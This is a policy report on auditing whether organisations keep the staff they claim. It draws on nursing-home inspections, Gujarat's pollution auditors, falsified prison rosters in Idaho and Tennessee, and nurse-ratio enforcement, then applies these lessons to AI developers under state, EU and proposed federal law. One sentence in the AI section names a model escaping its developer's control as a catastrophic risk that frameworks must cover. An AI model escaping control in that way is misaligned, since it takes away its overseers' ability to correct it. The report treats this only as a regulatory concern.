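CMS did not track which states used contractors and could not easily tell which inspections contractors had carried out. It considered supervising them to be the states' job and said it lacked the staff to do it. CMS also hires some of the same companies to repeat a sample of state inspections to check their quality. The auditors identified this as a possible conflict of interest, because a company could end up checking its own work.

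The audit is evidence of weak supervision, but it doesn't show that contract inspectors are unqualified or do worse work than state employees. Testing that would require checking the inspectors' licences and comparing the two groups' results at similar homes. CMS agreed to start recording whether each inspector is an employee or a contractor, which would make the comparison easier. It also agreed to confirm that states have procedures to ensure contractors meet federal requirements.

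Inspectors also differ in how well they know a site. A newcomer may not realise that a nurse on the roster normally works in another building, or that a locked room has guards in it. A resident inspector is more likely to know these things, but the staff also learn the resident's habits. The former manager at Peach Bottom wrote that guards already knew about the NRC's night-time checks. Having an outside inspector join some of the resident's tours, at times the resident hasn't chosen, would make the checks less predictable while still using the resident's knowledge of the site.

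## Commissioning an independent audit

A regulator with too few inspectors can have outside auditors examine an organisation's staffing. How far it can trust their findings depends on choices it makes before they start work:

- who selects the auditor, and who pays;
- which shifts, posts and dates the auditor samples;
- whether the auditor can see original records and interview staff;
- who receives the report;
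- who checks the auditor.

Organisations usually hire and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports problems risks losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a regulator removes that risk.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must have a yearly audit. For the factories in the study, a private firm visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, then reported to the factory and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

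But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

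1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

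The other factories kept the old system, but towards the end the colleges also took readings at a sample of them. Auditors under the old system had reported 7 percent of these factories above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors had also reported 73 percent of the factories just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the colleges found 19 percent in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

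Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the regulator had changed the rules, so choosing more honest firms can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell at the factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, so a few very dirty factories account for much of the fall. Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not clearly change. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit.

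Duflo and colleagues suggest that penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time.

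### What applies to staffing

Staffing auditors can have the same conflict of interest. A nursing home that chooses its own auditor may prefer one who accepts a schedule as proof that a nurse was there. Random assignment and payment from a central pool would remove that incentive. False reports were common in Gujarat even though auditors had to be changed every three years and could lose their certification, which suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on either rule.

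A staffing audit is harder to re-check than a pollution reading. A second pollution reading ten days later is a reasonable test of the first, but a second checker can't observe a shift that has already ended. They would have to visit during the same shift as the first checker or go through the same timesheets and time-clock records.

The Gujarat experiment tested a remedy for dishonest auditors, not for falsified records. An honest auditor assigned at random could still accept a forged roster. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the study's first year, but a newer industry such as AI development may have only a few.

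The fall in pollution is the least informative result about staffing, because a factory may be able to cut its emissions by running equipment it already owns, while a nursing home has to find and keep a nurse. A regulator that copied Gujarat's reforms could reasonably expect more accurate reports, but it should expect more staff only if a bad report would cost the organisation more than hiring them.

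### Counting empty guard posts in Idaho

An auditor can also give a misleading answer by examining only some shifts. Corrections Corporation of America (CCA), now CoreCivic, ran the Idaho Correctional Center under a state contract that listed mandatory posts, typically 55 on the day shift and 37 at night. In September 2011, CCA settled a prisoners' lawsuit over violence and understaffing, promising to follow the contract's staffing plan.

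In April 2013, CCA admitted that staff had falsified records. The state announced that over seven months, guards had been absent for nearly 4,800 hours from security posts where they were listed as working. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2013), a company investigator looking into an unrelated harassment complaint had heard about empty posts, and CCA then hired a law firm to investigate. The lawyers arrived at the 4,800-hour figure mainly by comparing rosters with time records for night shifts from April to October 2012.

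CCA called the investigation "extensive" but did not mention that the published total excluded the day shift. CCA already knew of gaps on that shift, because the lawyers had found about 153 undocumented hours in a less detailed check of day shifts in May.

The state then hired the accounting firm KPMG to examine all of 2012. KPMG's *Idaho Department of Corrections Report* (2013) compares more than 700 handwritten rosters with the time records that CCA used for payroll. Each count of the hours covered something different:

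| Who counted | What they examined | Hours in question |
|---|---|---|
| CCA's lawyers | Mainly night shifts, April to October 2012 | About 4,800 |
| State prison officials | About 20 days from April 2013 onwards | 18 to about 40 a day |
| KPMG | Day and night shifts, all of 2012 | 26,253 |

KPMG divided its total into four groups:

- 9,863 hours when someone was absent, arrived late or left early;
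- 8,766 hours when a mandatory post went to someone without an officer's job code;
- 4,494 hours when a roster had the same person in two places at once;
- 3,130 hours with other problems, such as mandatory posts missing from the roster.

The firm's monthly figures for the seven months the lawyers examined add up to about 16,700 hours, three and a half times the published 4,800. The missing day shifts probably don't explain the whole difference, because the firm found more discrepancies at night than during the day.

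The two counts may also have used different rules for who could fill a post. One of CCA's lawyers argued that some people without an officer's job code might still be certified officers. State officials had told CCA in 2010 that putting case managers in officers' posts was unacceptable. Removing all the hours in that group leaves about 10,800 for the seven months, still more than twice the published figure.

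According to the Associated Press (2014), CCA's spokesman called the work "rife with errors" and claimed it overstated the shortfall by more than a third. Reducing 26,253 hours by a third would leave about 17,500.

The true number of empty hours could be higher or lower than 26,253. KPMG assumed that the payroll records were correct, left out hours it could not classify with any confidence, and stated that its work was not an audit in the accounting profession's sense. It also worked from print-outs that CCA had supplied, as the Associated Press (2014) reported. Still, the evidence is strong that 4,800 was far too low.

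### What the court required

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held CCA in contempt in September 2013, before KPMG had finished, because the company had not taken all reasonable steps to keep its promise. Posts were still going unfilled in the weeks before the hearings. When two officers shared a post, the old rosters listed both names without hours, so a reader couldn't tell whether they had taken turns or one of them was also listed somewhere else. The warden at the time testified that he had never walked around the prison to compare the roster with the officers on duty.

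CCA had offered to pay for an independent monitor but later argued that the state's oversight was enough. The court ordered one anyway, because it wanted someone who answered directly to it. CCA and the prisoners had five days to agree on a monitor, after which the judge would choose. This arrangement gives the organisation some say in choosing the auditor, but lets the other side refuse a lenient one.

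The court expected the monitor to check rosters and time records and to use random methods such as visits. It also extended the settlement by two years and set a fine of $100 for each vacant hour beyond the first 12 in a month. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in May 2016, according to Prison Legal News' *Corrections Corporation of America Held in Contempt of Court for Falsifying Records*. The Associated Press (2014) reported that CCA separately agreed to pay the state $1 million for the understaffing.

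Idaho had known for years that mandatory posts were going unfilled. Boise State Public Radio (2013) found that the state's contract monitor had counted more than 500 vacancies between April and August 2010, and nearly 300 more in March 2011. The state issued a breach-of-contract notice but told CCA in June 2011 that it would not seek damages. A better audit in 2010 would have made little difference unless the state had been willing to act on it.

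### Missing rosters in Tennessee

Tennessee's auditors found similar problems at a prison run by the same company, though they had far fewer records to work with. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Department of Correction Performance Audit Report* (2017) covers staffing at two of the company's prisons, Trousdale Turner and Whiteville. The Comptroller's office is separate from the prison department and reports to the state legislature, which uses such audits to decide whether to continue the department.

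For each prison, the auditors chose a separate random set of three days in each of nine months and asked for the signed roster from every shift. Whiteville supplied all 54 rosters. Trousdale Turner supplied 51 percent of the 72 the auditors expected, and the rosters it sent for October and November 2016 were blank.

Even with so much missing, the auditors found 44 unstaffed critical posts at Trousdale Turner in a sample of days from three months. The department's policy requires the prison to fill these posts whatever the circumstances. On one day in March 2017, 11 officers worked 16-hour shifts.

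A regulator should decide before the audit how the auditor will treat missing records. If the auditor leaves them out, a prison with an empty post can improve its result by losing the roster. Counting every missing roster as a violation would be too harsh, because the post may have been filled. The auditor can report one result with all missing rosters counted as violations and another with none counted, and ask the organisation for other proof, such as time-clock entries.

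The auditors also had to know which staffing plan applied on each date. In April 2017, Trousdale Turner's managers adopted a new plan that cut the number of required officers from 196 to 183, but the department did not approve it until June. Anyone who judged April's rosters by the new plan would have missed shortages under the one the state had approved.

The auditors found other errors by checking the company's monthly staffing reports for consistency. At Trousdale Turner and a third prison, Hardeman County, the reports listed hires and departures that didn't match the number of vacancies, and different job titles under the same position number. An auditor can find contradictions like these without visiting the site, but these errors don't show how many people were at work.

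The state's corrections chief told reporters that the department had not fined the company for the shortages because the company seemed to be trying hard to fill vacancies, and he promised stricter enforcement (Associated Press, 2017). In 2020, the Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury issued another audit with 18 findings, and the Comptroller's *Tennessee Department of Correction Leaders Must Improve Oversight* lists the department's supervision as the first. The Independent reported that some of the problems from 2017 and 2020 appeared again in a later audit.

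### Access, reporting and checking the auditor

The Idaho and Tennessee cases suggest that an auditor's contract should let the auditor take data directly from the timekeeping system, including any later changes to an entry, rather than depend on print-outs. The contract should also let the auditor choose the dates and keep them secret until it is too late to prepare the records.

Asking officers which posts are usually empty can help an auditor choose which shifts to examine in more detail. KPMG's list of its sources includes rosters, time records and discussions with state officials and CCA's lawyers, but no interviews with officers. A former officer told the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho that the prison's staff all knew about the shortages.

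The regulator should receive the full report when the organisation does, with a description of everything the auditor left out. CCA's lawyers reported to CCA, which could then announce the total without explaining that it covered only nights. If a report contains sensitive details, such as the number of guards in each part of a prison, the regulator can publish a shorter version.

Whoever re-checks an auditor's work should have nothing to gain from the result. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did not compete with the auditors they checked, because under the rules the colleges audited a different class of factory. The companies that CMS hires to re-check nursing-home inspections may lack that independence.

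### How many records to check

An auditor rarely needs to examine every record to estimate how common a fault is. Suppose she draws 100 nurses' monthly records at random and finds faults in 45, the number in the June 2026 audit of nursing-home data. Her best estimate of the fault rate is 45 percent. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.098

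The true rate is therefore likely to be between about 35 and 55 percent. That range is wide, but it is enough to conclude that faults are common. She would need 400 records to halve the margin of error, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

A sample of 100 nurses gives nearly the same margin of error whether the sector has 1,000 nurses or 100,000, provided every nurse has the same chance of selection. In Tennessee, the auditors chose the days at random but used their own judgement to choose which posts to review, and they warned that the errors in their samples did not support statistically valid projections.

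An auditor who finds no faults in a random sample of records can only set an upper limit on the fault rate. If 5 percent of records were faulty, the chance that 59 random records would all be correct would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 percent. If she finds no faults in 59 records, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. To show that it is below 1 percent with the same confidence, she would need 299 records without a fault.

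If one of the 59 records is faulty, she can no longer make the claim and would need a larger sample. She should plan for this from the start, for example by sampling 93 records and allowing one fault, which gives the same confidence. If she instead kept adding records after each disappointing result until the total looked acceptable, the stated confidence would be false.

### One small site

A sample of 59 or 100 records can describe a whole sector, but it contains at most a few from any one site. Checking 59 records at each of about 15,000 nursing homes would mean checking about 885,000 records.

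Even then, the result might not show whether a particular home had complied with the daily nurse rule. If an auditor checks 59 random days at a home and finds a nurse on all of them, the home could still have had no nurse on a dozen other days that year. If the home had no nurse on just one day, the auditor would have to check 347 of the 365 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

An audit's result also depends on what it counts as one item, such as an hour or a day. Idaho officials examined about 20 days and found between 18 and about 40 vacant hours on each. The prison's mandatory posts required roughly 1,100 hours a day, so only about 2 to 4 percent of the required time was vacant, but the prison had broken its contract on every day checked.

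Suppose 2 percent of shifts at individual posts were empty. An auditor who checked 59 shifts picked at random from across the year would have a 30 percent chance of finding no empty post. Checking all 92 posts on one ordinary day would probably reveal the violation. At a single site, checking every post on a few days is therefore often better than spreading the same number of checks over the year.

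If the site's records are electronic, an auditor can check every shift against the rule and use sampling only to test whether the records are accurate. In Idaho, an auditor could have searched a whole year of time records for gaps, then made a few surprise visits to test their accuracy. If a nursing home has only one infection-control nurse, sampling post-holders isn't possible, so the auditor should examine all the available evidence about that nurse's hours and work.

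## Hearing from staff and penalising false returns

If a nursing home has only one infection-control nurse, some of the best evidence about her work comes from her colleagues. They know whether she spent a shift tracing an infection or covering for a missing charge nurse, and whether managers ever act on her advice. Payroll records show the same hours either way, and an inspector who visits once a year will probably not be there on a day when she is pulled away.

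Staff also notice an empty shift, because they have to do the missing person's work. Two nursing homes near Pittsburgh hid shortages by adding names to their staffing sheets, according to the IRS's *Pittsburgh-area nursing home companies ordered to pay more than $15 million* (2025). Some of the people listed weren't working or weren't in the building. McKnight's reported that prosecutors also alleged the homes had staff clock in for shifts they never intended to work. The sheets might therefore have matched the time-clock records in an audit, but anyone who worked those shifts could have seen who was missing.

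Staff and the public can help a regulator in several ways:

- A complaint can name the unit, the date and the missing person, so an investigator knows which records to request.
- An objection form, which nurses' unions in the US often supply, lets a nurse record during a shift that she considers her assignment unsafe. If she gives her manager a copy, it also helps to prove that the manager knew.
- A public notice of staffing levels, like the one nursing homes must post at each shift, lets people compare the stated numbers with the staff they can see.
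- A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the worker. Some newer laws protect staff at AI companies.
- The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and claim a share of the money recovered.

### Complaints about California's nurse ratios

California limits the number of patients per nurse in each type of hospital unit, for example to two in critical care, and hospitals must meet the limit at all times. The state's Department of Public Health reviews compliance at an inspection every three years. In between, it relies mostly on complaints. The California Legislature's *SB 596* (2025), an analysis of a bill to tighten enforcement, gives the department's figures for a three-year period:

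| Reports of ratio violations | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints, and incidents reported by hospitals themselves | 1,328 |
| Complaints confirmed | 1,071 |
| Hospitals' own reports confirmed | 28 |
| Violations that led to a fine | 25 |

The department confirmed 83 percent of the reports. Hospitals had made only 28 of the 1,099 confirmed reports, so the department would probably have missed most of these violations if it had relied on hospitals to report their own shortages. The figures don't separate complaints by staff from those by patients or relatives.

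The department issued fines for about 2 percent of confirmed reports. That may understate the share of violations that led to fines, because several nurses can complain about the same shift. If every three confirmed complaints were about one violation, there were 385 separate violations, including those the hospitals reported themselves, and the department issued fines for 6.5 percent of them.

The low number is surprising because the law requires the California Department of Public Health to fine hospitals $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. But the department's *AFL 23-27*, a letter to hospitals, explained that several violations found on one inspection counted as one. A hospital could also avoid a fine by showing that the shortage was unpredictable and uncontrollable, that it had acted promptly, and that it had used up its list of on-call nurses and its charge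 nurse. Nurses reported that some hospitals claimed to have exhausted the list after phoning a few people.

The totals don't show how many violations went without a fine for each reason. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the department explain to complainants why it had not imposed a fine. His *AB 2899 Veto Message* (2024) pointed out that the department already published detailed findings online. A researcher could review those findings case by case, but a yearly count of the reasons would make it much easier to tell whether the department was too lenient.

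By June 2024, the department's public dashboard listed 13 fines totalling $345,000. Each fine was $15,000 for a first violation or $30,000 for a repeat, so three must have been for first violations and ten for repeats.

The rules became stricter in January 2026. According to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 26-04* (2026), violations on separate days now count separately, and a short-staffed shift that runs past midnight can count as two violations. Under the old rule, a first offender found short of nurses on five days in one inspection would have paid $15,000. It would now pay $135,000 if the later days count as repeat violations.

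Hospitals must also document which nurses they assigned to each unit. The on-call list must consist of nurses scheduled to be on call for that unit and shift, or assigned to a pool that covers several units, so phoning off-duty nurses no longer counts as exhausting the list. The California Hospital Association objected that this would disrupt scheduling systems and raise costs, since under most contracts nurses earn half their basic rate while on call.

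Investigators also need to move quickly, because the shift is over by the time anyone arrives. State law requires a visit within about two days when a complaint suggests imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 596* (2025). An early version of the bill gave the department 10 business days to start investigating other ratio complaints, but the September summary no longer included that deadline.

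### Charging the government for staff it didn't get

Christine Martino-Fleming coordinated staff training at South Bay, a company that ran mental health clinics in Massachusetts. The law firm Waters Kraus says she tried several times to warn her superiors about unlicensed and unsupervised staff. She then brought a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act and the state's equivalent law.

The state joined her suit in 2018. It alleged that staff at South Bay's 17 facilities lacked the required licences, qualifications or supervision, and that the company billed Medicaid as if they had them, Raymond reported for Reuters. South Bay settled for $4 million that year. Its private-equity owner, HIG Capital, later agreed to pay $19.95 million, and two former executives another $5.05 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

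The payments total $29 million, about 23 percent of the $125.4 million that the state said its Medicaid programme paid South Bay from 2009 to 2017. The settlements don't establish how much of that money paid for unqualified staff, so the companies may have paid more or less than they gained.

South Bay's payroll records could have been accurate, because the staff existed and came to work. The alleged fraud concerned their qualifications and supervision, and someone who organised their training was well placed to notice problems with both.

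A court can take years to decide who owes money in a whistleblower suit, so a regulator that receives an allegation of inflated staff numbers should check current shifts straight away. Two nurses sued St. Margaret's Center, an Albany nursing facility for chronically ill and disabled children, in January 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. They alleged that it had inflated its staff numbers, as WGY's *Albany Nursing Home To Pay $1.3M For Child Neglect, Medicaid Fraud* (2026) reported. The centre later admitted neglecting residents from 2018 through 2023, which means the neglect continued for at least a year after the nurses sued.

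Some whistleblowers are outsiders, people and firms that search public data for signs of fraud. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports nearly 1,300 whistleblower suits in fiscal year 2025. The Justice Department attributes more than 45 percent of whistleblower suits filed since fiscal 2024 to these outsiders. They can find impossible numbers, but they are less likely to detect a false return whose figures all look plausible.

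Both kinds of evidence could have helped in a recent Rhode Island case. An opioid treatment provider and its former chief executive agreed to pay $10.2 million over allegations that counsellors had too many patients to provide the required counselling. Anyone who knew how many patients and counsellors there were could have worked that out. The government also alleged that the provider had altered and backdated records, which its staff would have been better placed to notice.

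The False Claims Act covers only claims that involve government money. If a company sells only to private customers, its staff could not sue under the Act when it leaves a required safety post empty.

### When staff stay silent or have another motive

A law against retaliation helps only if staff trust it. If three nurses were on a short-staffed night shift and one complains, their manager has only three people to suspect, even if the regulator withholds the name. Someone who has seen a colleague lose shifts after complaining may keep quiet. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a site is fully staffed, and inspectors still need to visit sites where nobody complains.

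Employees may also lose money by speaking up. Suppose an engineer at a private company has shares that will be worth $500,000 if the company goes public next year. Reporting an empty safety post could delay the listing, so the engineer has a strong reason to wait. A bonus that depends on profit creates a similar but smaller conflict. If the allegation about the Pittsburgh homes is true, the people who clocked in without working had even less reason to report the practice, because they had taken part in it.

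Other employees complain for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a pay dispute or a dismissal. At the Pittsburgh trial, the defence argued that 20 former employees had personal motives. Some had been fired, and some had immunity in exchange for testifying. The jury still convicted both companies of falsifying records.

A hostile witness can still be right about an unfilled shift, so the regulator should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the witness's motives, such as a text message asking someone to cover the shift or an objection form from that night. California confirmed 83 percent of complaints about nurse ratios, which suggests that most had some substance. The other 17 percent were not necessarily false, because investigators may have found too little evidence either way.

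### How large a fine has to be

Even a reliable complaint will change little if the fine is cheaper than the missing nurse. For an organisation that considers only money, a fine deters a violation if:

chance of detection × fine > saving

Suppose leaving a post empty saves $200,000 a year, and the regulator finds such posts one time in five. To deter this, the fine must be more than $200,000 ÷ 0.2, or $1 million. A $500,000 fine has an expected cost of only $100,000 a year, so the organisation is better off breaking the rule.

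Better detection reduces the fine needed to deter violations. If staff complaints raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, a fine just above $400,000 would be enough. A regulator that can't raise its fines may still be able to deter violations by making it safer for staff to report them.

But the formula must use the chance of paying a fine, which also depends on what the regulator does after it finds a violation. In California, only 25 of 1,099 confirmed reports led to fines. A regulator that detected one empty post in five and fined violations at that rate would need a fine of about $44 million to deter violations that save the same $200,000. Imposing moderate fines consistently would be much more practical.

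Illinois bases its fines for nursing homes on what the homes save by leaving posts unfilled. Under the Illinois General Assembly's formula, a home pays 125 percent of the wages and benefits for its missing hours on a first offence, 150 percent on a second and 200 percent after that, according to Gallagher's *Illinois nursing homes face new fines in 2025 for understaffing*. These fines deter a shortage only if the expected fine exceeds the savings, so the chance of being fined must be above 80, 67 and 50 percent respectively.

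Those chances are realistic when a home reports its shortage accurately, because the state applies the formula to staffing data every quarter, but much less so when a home falsifies its return. Under the Illinois formula, an honest home that saved $200,000 by understaffing would pay $250,000. If a dishonest home had a one-in-five chance of being caught, its total penalty would have to exceed $1.25 million for lying to cost more on average than admitting the shortage. A regulator therefore needs to penalise false returns much more heavily than honest shortfalls, because otherwise raising the fine for understaffing gives homes more reason to lie.

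Making a dishonest company repay only what it gained has the same weakness, because companies that escape detection keep everything. The Pittsburgh companies had to pay about $15.4 million in restitution and serve periods of probation. If the restitution only matched their gain, a similar company would still have a financial reason to take the risk.

Delays also weaken deterrence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 77* said the state would impose these fines by January 2021, but the statute now gives a start date of July 2025. The General Assembly's bill *SB1465* (2025) proposed fining homes only if they missed the minimum by more than 20 percent. A home that needed 350 hours a day could then provide 280 without being fined.

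### Sanctions other than fines

A regulator can lower an organisation's public rating, as CMS does when nursing homes file no payroll data. This costs little and can affect every site, but it works only if customers can go elsewhere, so a home with a waiting list may lose nothing.

Stopping admissions reduces a home's income but helps its remaining residents, because the same staff have fewer people to look after as others leave. Tennessee temporarily suspended admissions to a 131-bed home in June 2023 after an inspection found conditions likely to be harmful. The Department of Justice's *American Health Companies, dba American Health Partners, Agrees to Pay* alleges poor care at the home from 2019 to 2024, so the suspension may not have solved the problem. The home's former owner paid about $2.1 million to settle, with no finding of liability.

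Fining a company may not worry the manager who signed its staffing return, especially if the manager has since left. Managers have more reason to worry if they are personally liable for the returns they sign, as the payments by South Bay's former executives illustrate. But it can be hard to prove what an individual knew. The Pittsburgh jury convicted the companies but acquitted all five individual defendants. A lawyer for one home's chief executive had argued that there was no evidence he ordered or completed the false records.

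A regulator could make it easier to prove that someone knew a return was false by requiring a named executive to compare each return with the timekeeping records and sign a statement that they match. The executive should be someone who controls the staffing budget, because few qualified people would want to be an infection-control nurse if the job made them liable for shortages they had no money to fix.

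Losing its licence would outweigh almost any saving an operator could make, but closing a home also forces its residents to move. A regulator may be so reluctant to do this that an operator discounts the threat. The threat is more believable if the regulator can first stop admissions or appoint a temporary manager, and has somewhere to move the residents.

### When the staff can't be found

The main objection to harsh penalties is that they can worsen the shortage they punish. A $1 million fine would pay for the $200,000 post for five years. If no qualified nurse lives nearby, a small home may close rather than keep paying fines, and its residents may have to move far from their families. Pressure can also make the remaining staff leave. The Alliance of Catholic Health Care, a hospital group, warned that California's on-call rules could increase burnout.

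Understaffing also wears nurses out. An early University of Pennsylvania study cited in the California analysis found high burnout among 29 percent of nurses in California, compared with 34 percent in New Jersey and 36 percent in Pennsylvania, which had no required ratios at the time. The comparison can't show that the ratios caused the difference, and it concerns the staffing rule, not the fines.

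A regulator can avoid punishing a home for a genuine local shortage by openly granting it a waiver, as the federal nurse rules allow. The waiver should have an end date, or the home will have little reason to keep recruiting. Very few US nursing homes had a waiver in 2018, although many reported days below the minimum.

A home that can't find a nurse has less reason to falsely report having one if it can get a waiver, and the regulator can reserve its highest penalties for homes that do so anyway. But the residents still have no nurse, so the home should tell them and their families about the waiver and who will respond in an emergency.

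## What AI developers must do now, and what is known about their safety staff

None of the main laws on advanced AI sets a minimum number of safety staff. A developer therefore needs no permission to operate without them, whereas a US nursing home needs a waiver to operate without a required nurse. The AI laws mostly require developers to write down their safety procedures, publish them and follow them, so the staffing a regulator can demand depends heavily on what the developer chose to write.

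### State laws and the promises they enforce

The laws apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). SB 53 adds stricter duties for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

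A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must also cover security and the developer's work with third parties, among other topics. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have a team of 30 people test models for dangerous capabilities, and another promises "an appropriately resourced team". If each employs 20 testers, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep staff numbers out of the framework.

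New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's law and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious safety incident. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law closely tracks the other two states' definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Illinois also became the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty starts in 2028 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Frameworks must cover internal governance, and the law has rules on the auditor's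 access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. That is an improvement, but an auditor can find a staffing shortage only by comparing staffing with a requirement. In Idaho, KPMG could count the hours when prison posts were empty because the state's contract listed every mandatory post. If a framework says only that the company maintains a strong safety team, the auditor has no required posts to count. The auditor could still check whether the team ran the tests the framework describes, which may be more useful than knowing the team's size.

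The fines are small compared with what a company could save by leaving safety posts unfilled. If each research post cost a hypothetical $500,000 a year, leaving ten unfilled would save $5 million a year. Even if California were certain to find out, a single $1 million fine would not deter a company that considered only money. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both less than the saving. The fines would exceed the saving if a state counted each empty post as a separate violation, since ten violations at $1 million each would cost $10 million.

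### When a complaint about staffing has legal protection

SB 53 gives special protection to California-based employees whose job includes assessing or managing catastrophic risk. A developer must not retaliate against them for reporting either of two things to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
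- a violation of the state's law on frontier AI.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these, but doesn't have to prove it.

If a developer's framework promised a safety post, leaving it empty breaks the law, and an employee who reports the vacancy is protected. If the framework didn't promise the post, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the vacancy creates a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder to establish. A vague framework can therefore weaken both the regulator's case and the employee's protection.

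California's general whistleblower law covers the company's other employees in the state, but only if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process for risk staff and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Illinois imposes stronger internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) also mentions confidential channels and protection from retaliation for employees who raise safety concerns.

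### The European duty to provide enough resources

The EU deals with staffing more directly. Its AI Act sets safety requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the requirements in August 2026.

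As Kodama and Chen summarise it, the code requires companies that sign it to:

- give risk management teams appropriate resources;
- keep risk management staff independent and reward them for estimating risks correctly;
- let employees challenge decisions about risk;
- provide enough staff, computing power and engineering support to evaluate each model.

These duties cover more of what matters than a headcount does. A team of 50 whose bonuses depend on releasing models quickly could meet a minimum of 30 but would struggle to meet the code's requirement on incentives. But "appropriate" leaves as much to the inspector's judgement as the American requirement for "sufficient" nurses does.

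The code gives one useful number, a recommended minimum of 20 business days for evaluators to have access to a model before release. An inspector could combine this with the amount of work to estimate how many evaluators a company needs. For instance, if the planned tests take 3,000 hours of staff time, and each person can work 160 hours in 20 days, the company needs about 19 evaluators. If it has six, it must allow more time, automate some tests or run fewer, and the inspector can ask which it did.

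The code also expects companies to use qualified independent evaluators, except for models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, earlier ones. These evaluators can supplement the company's own team, but a count of people who worked on an evaluation should list the two groups separately. Otherwise, a company could report outside contractors as permanent safety staff.

Signatories must tell their workers every year about their whistleblower protection policy, and they must not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks. The European AI Office, which oversees the rules, has an online form for such reports.

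### What Congress could require

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House (text dated July 2026), would require large frontier developers to have an annual audit of their compliance with their own frameworks. The auditor's report would have to assess each developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework.

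That wording covers both whether a developer has appointed someone and whether that person has enough authority. A chief safety officer who can't delay a release or get more testers should do badly on the second part. But the bill does not define "empowerment", so auditors could set very different standards unless the government told them what to look for.

The authority of safety bodies is already a concern at the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine AI companies, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also found it unclear which body within Google DeepMind could halt a model's deployment independently of executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer.

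The bill would give auditors access to records, systems and personnel, so they could interview staff as well as read the organisation chart. It would bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it would bar fees that depend on the findings. But the developer would still choose and pay its auditor, much as factories in Gujarat did when false reports were common.

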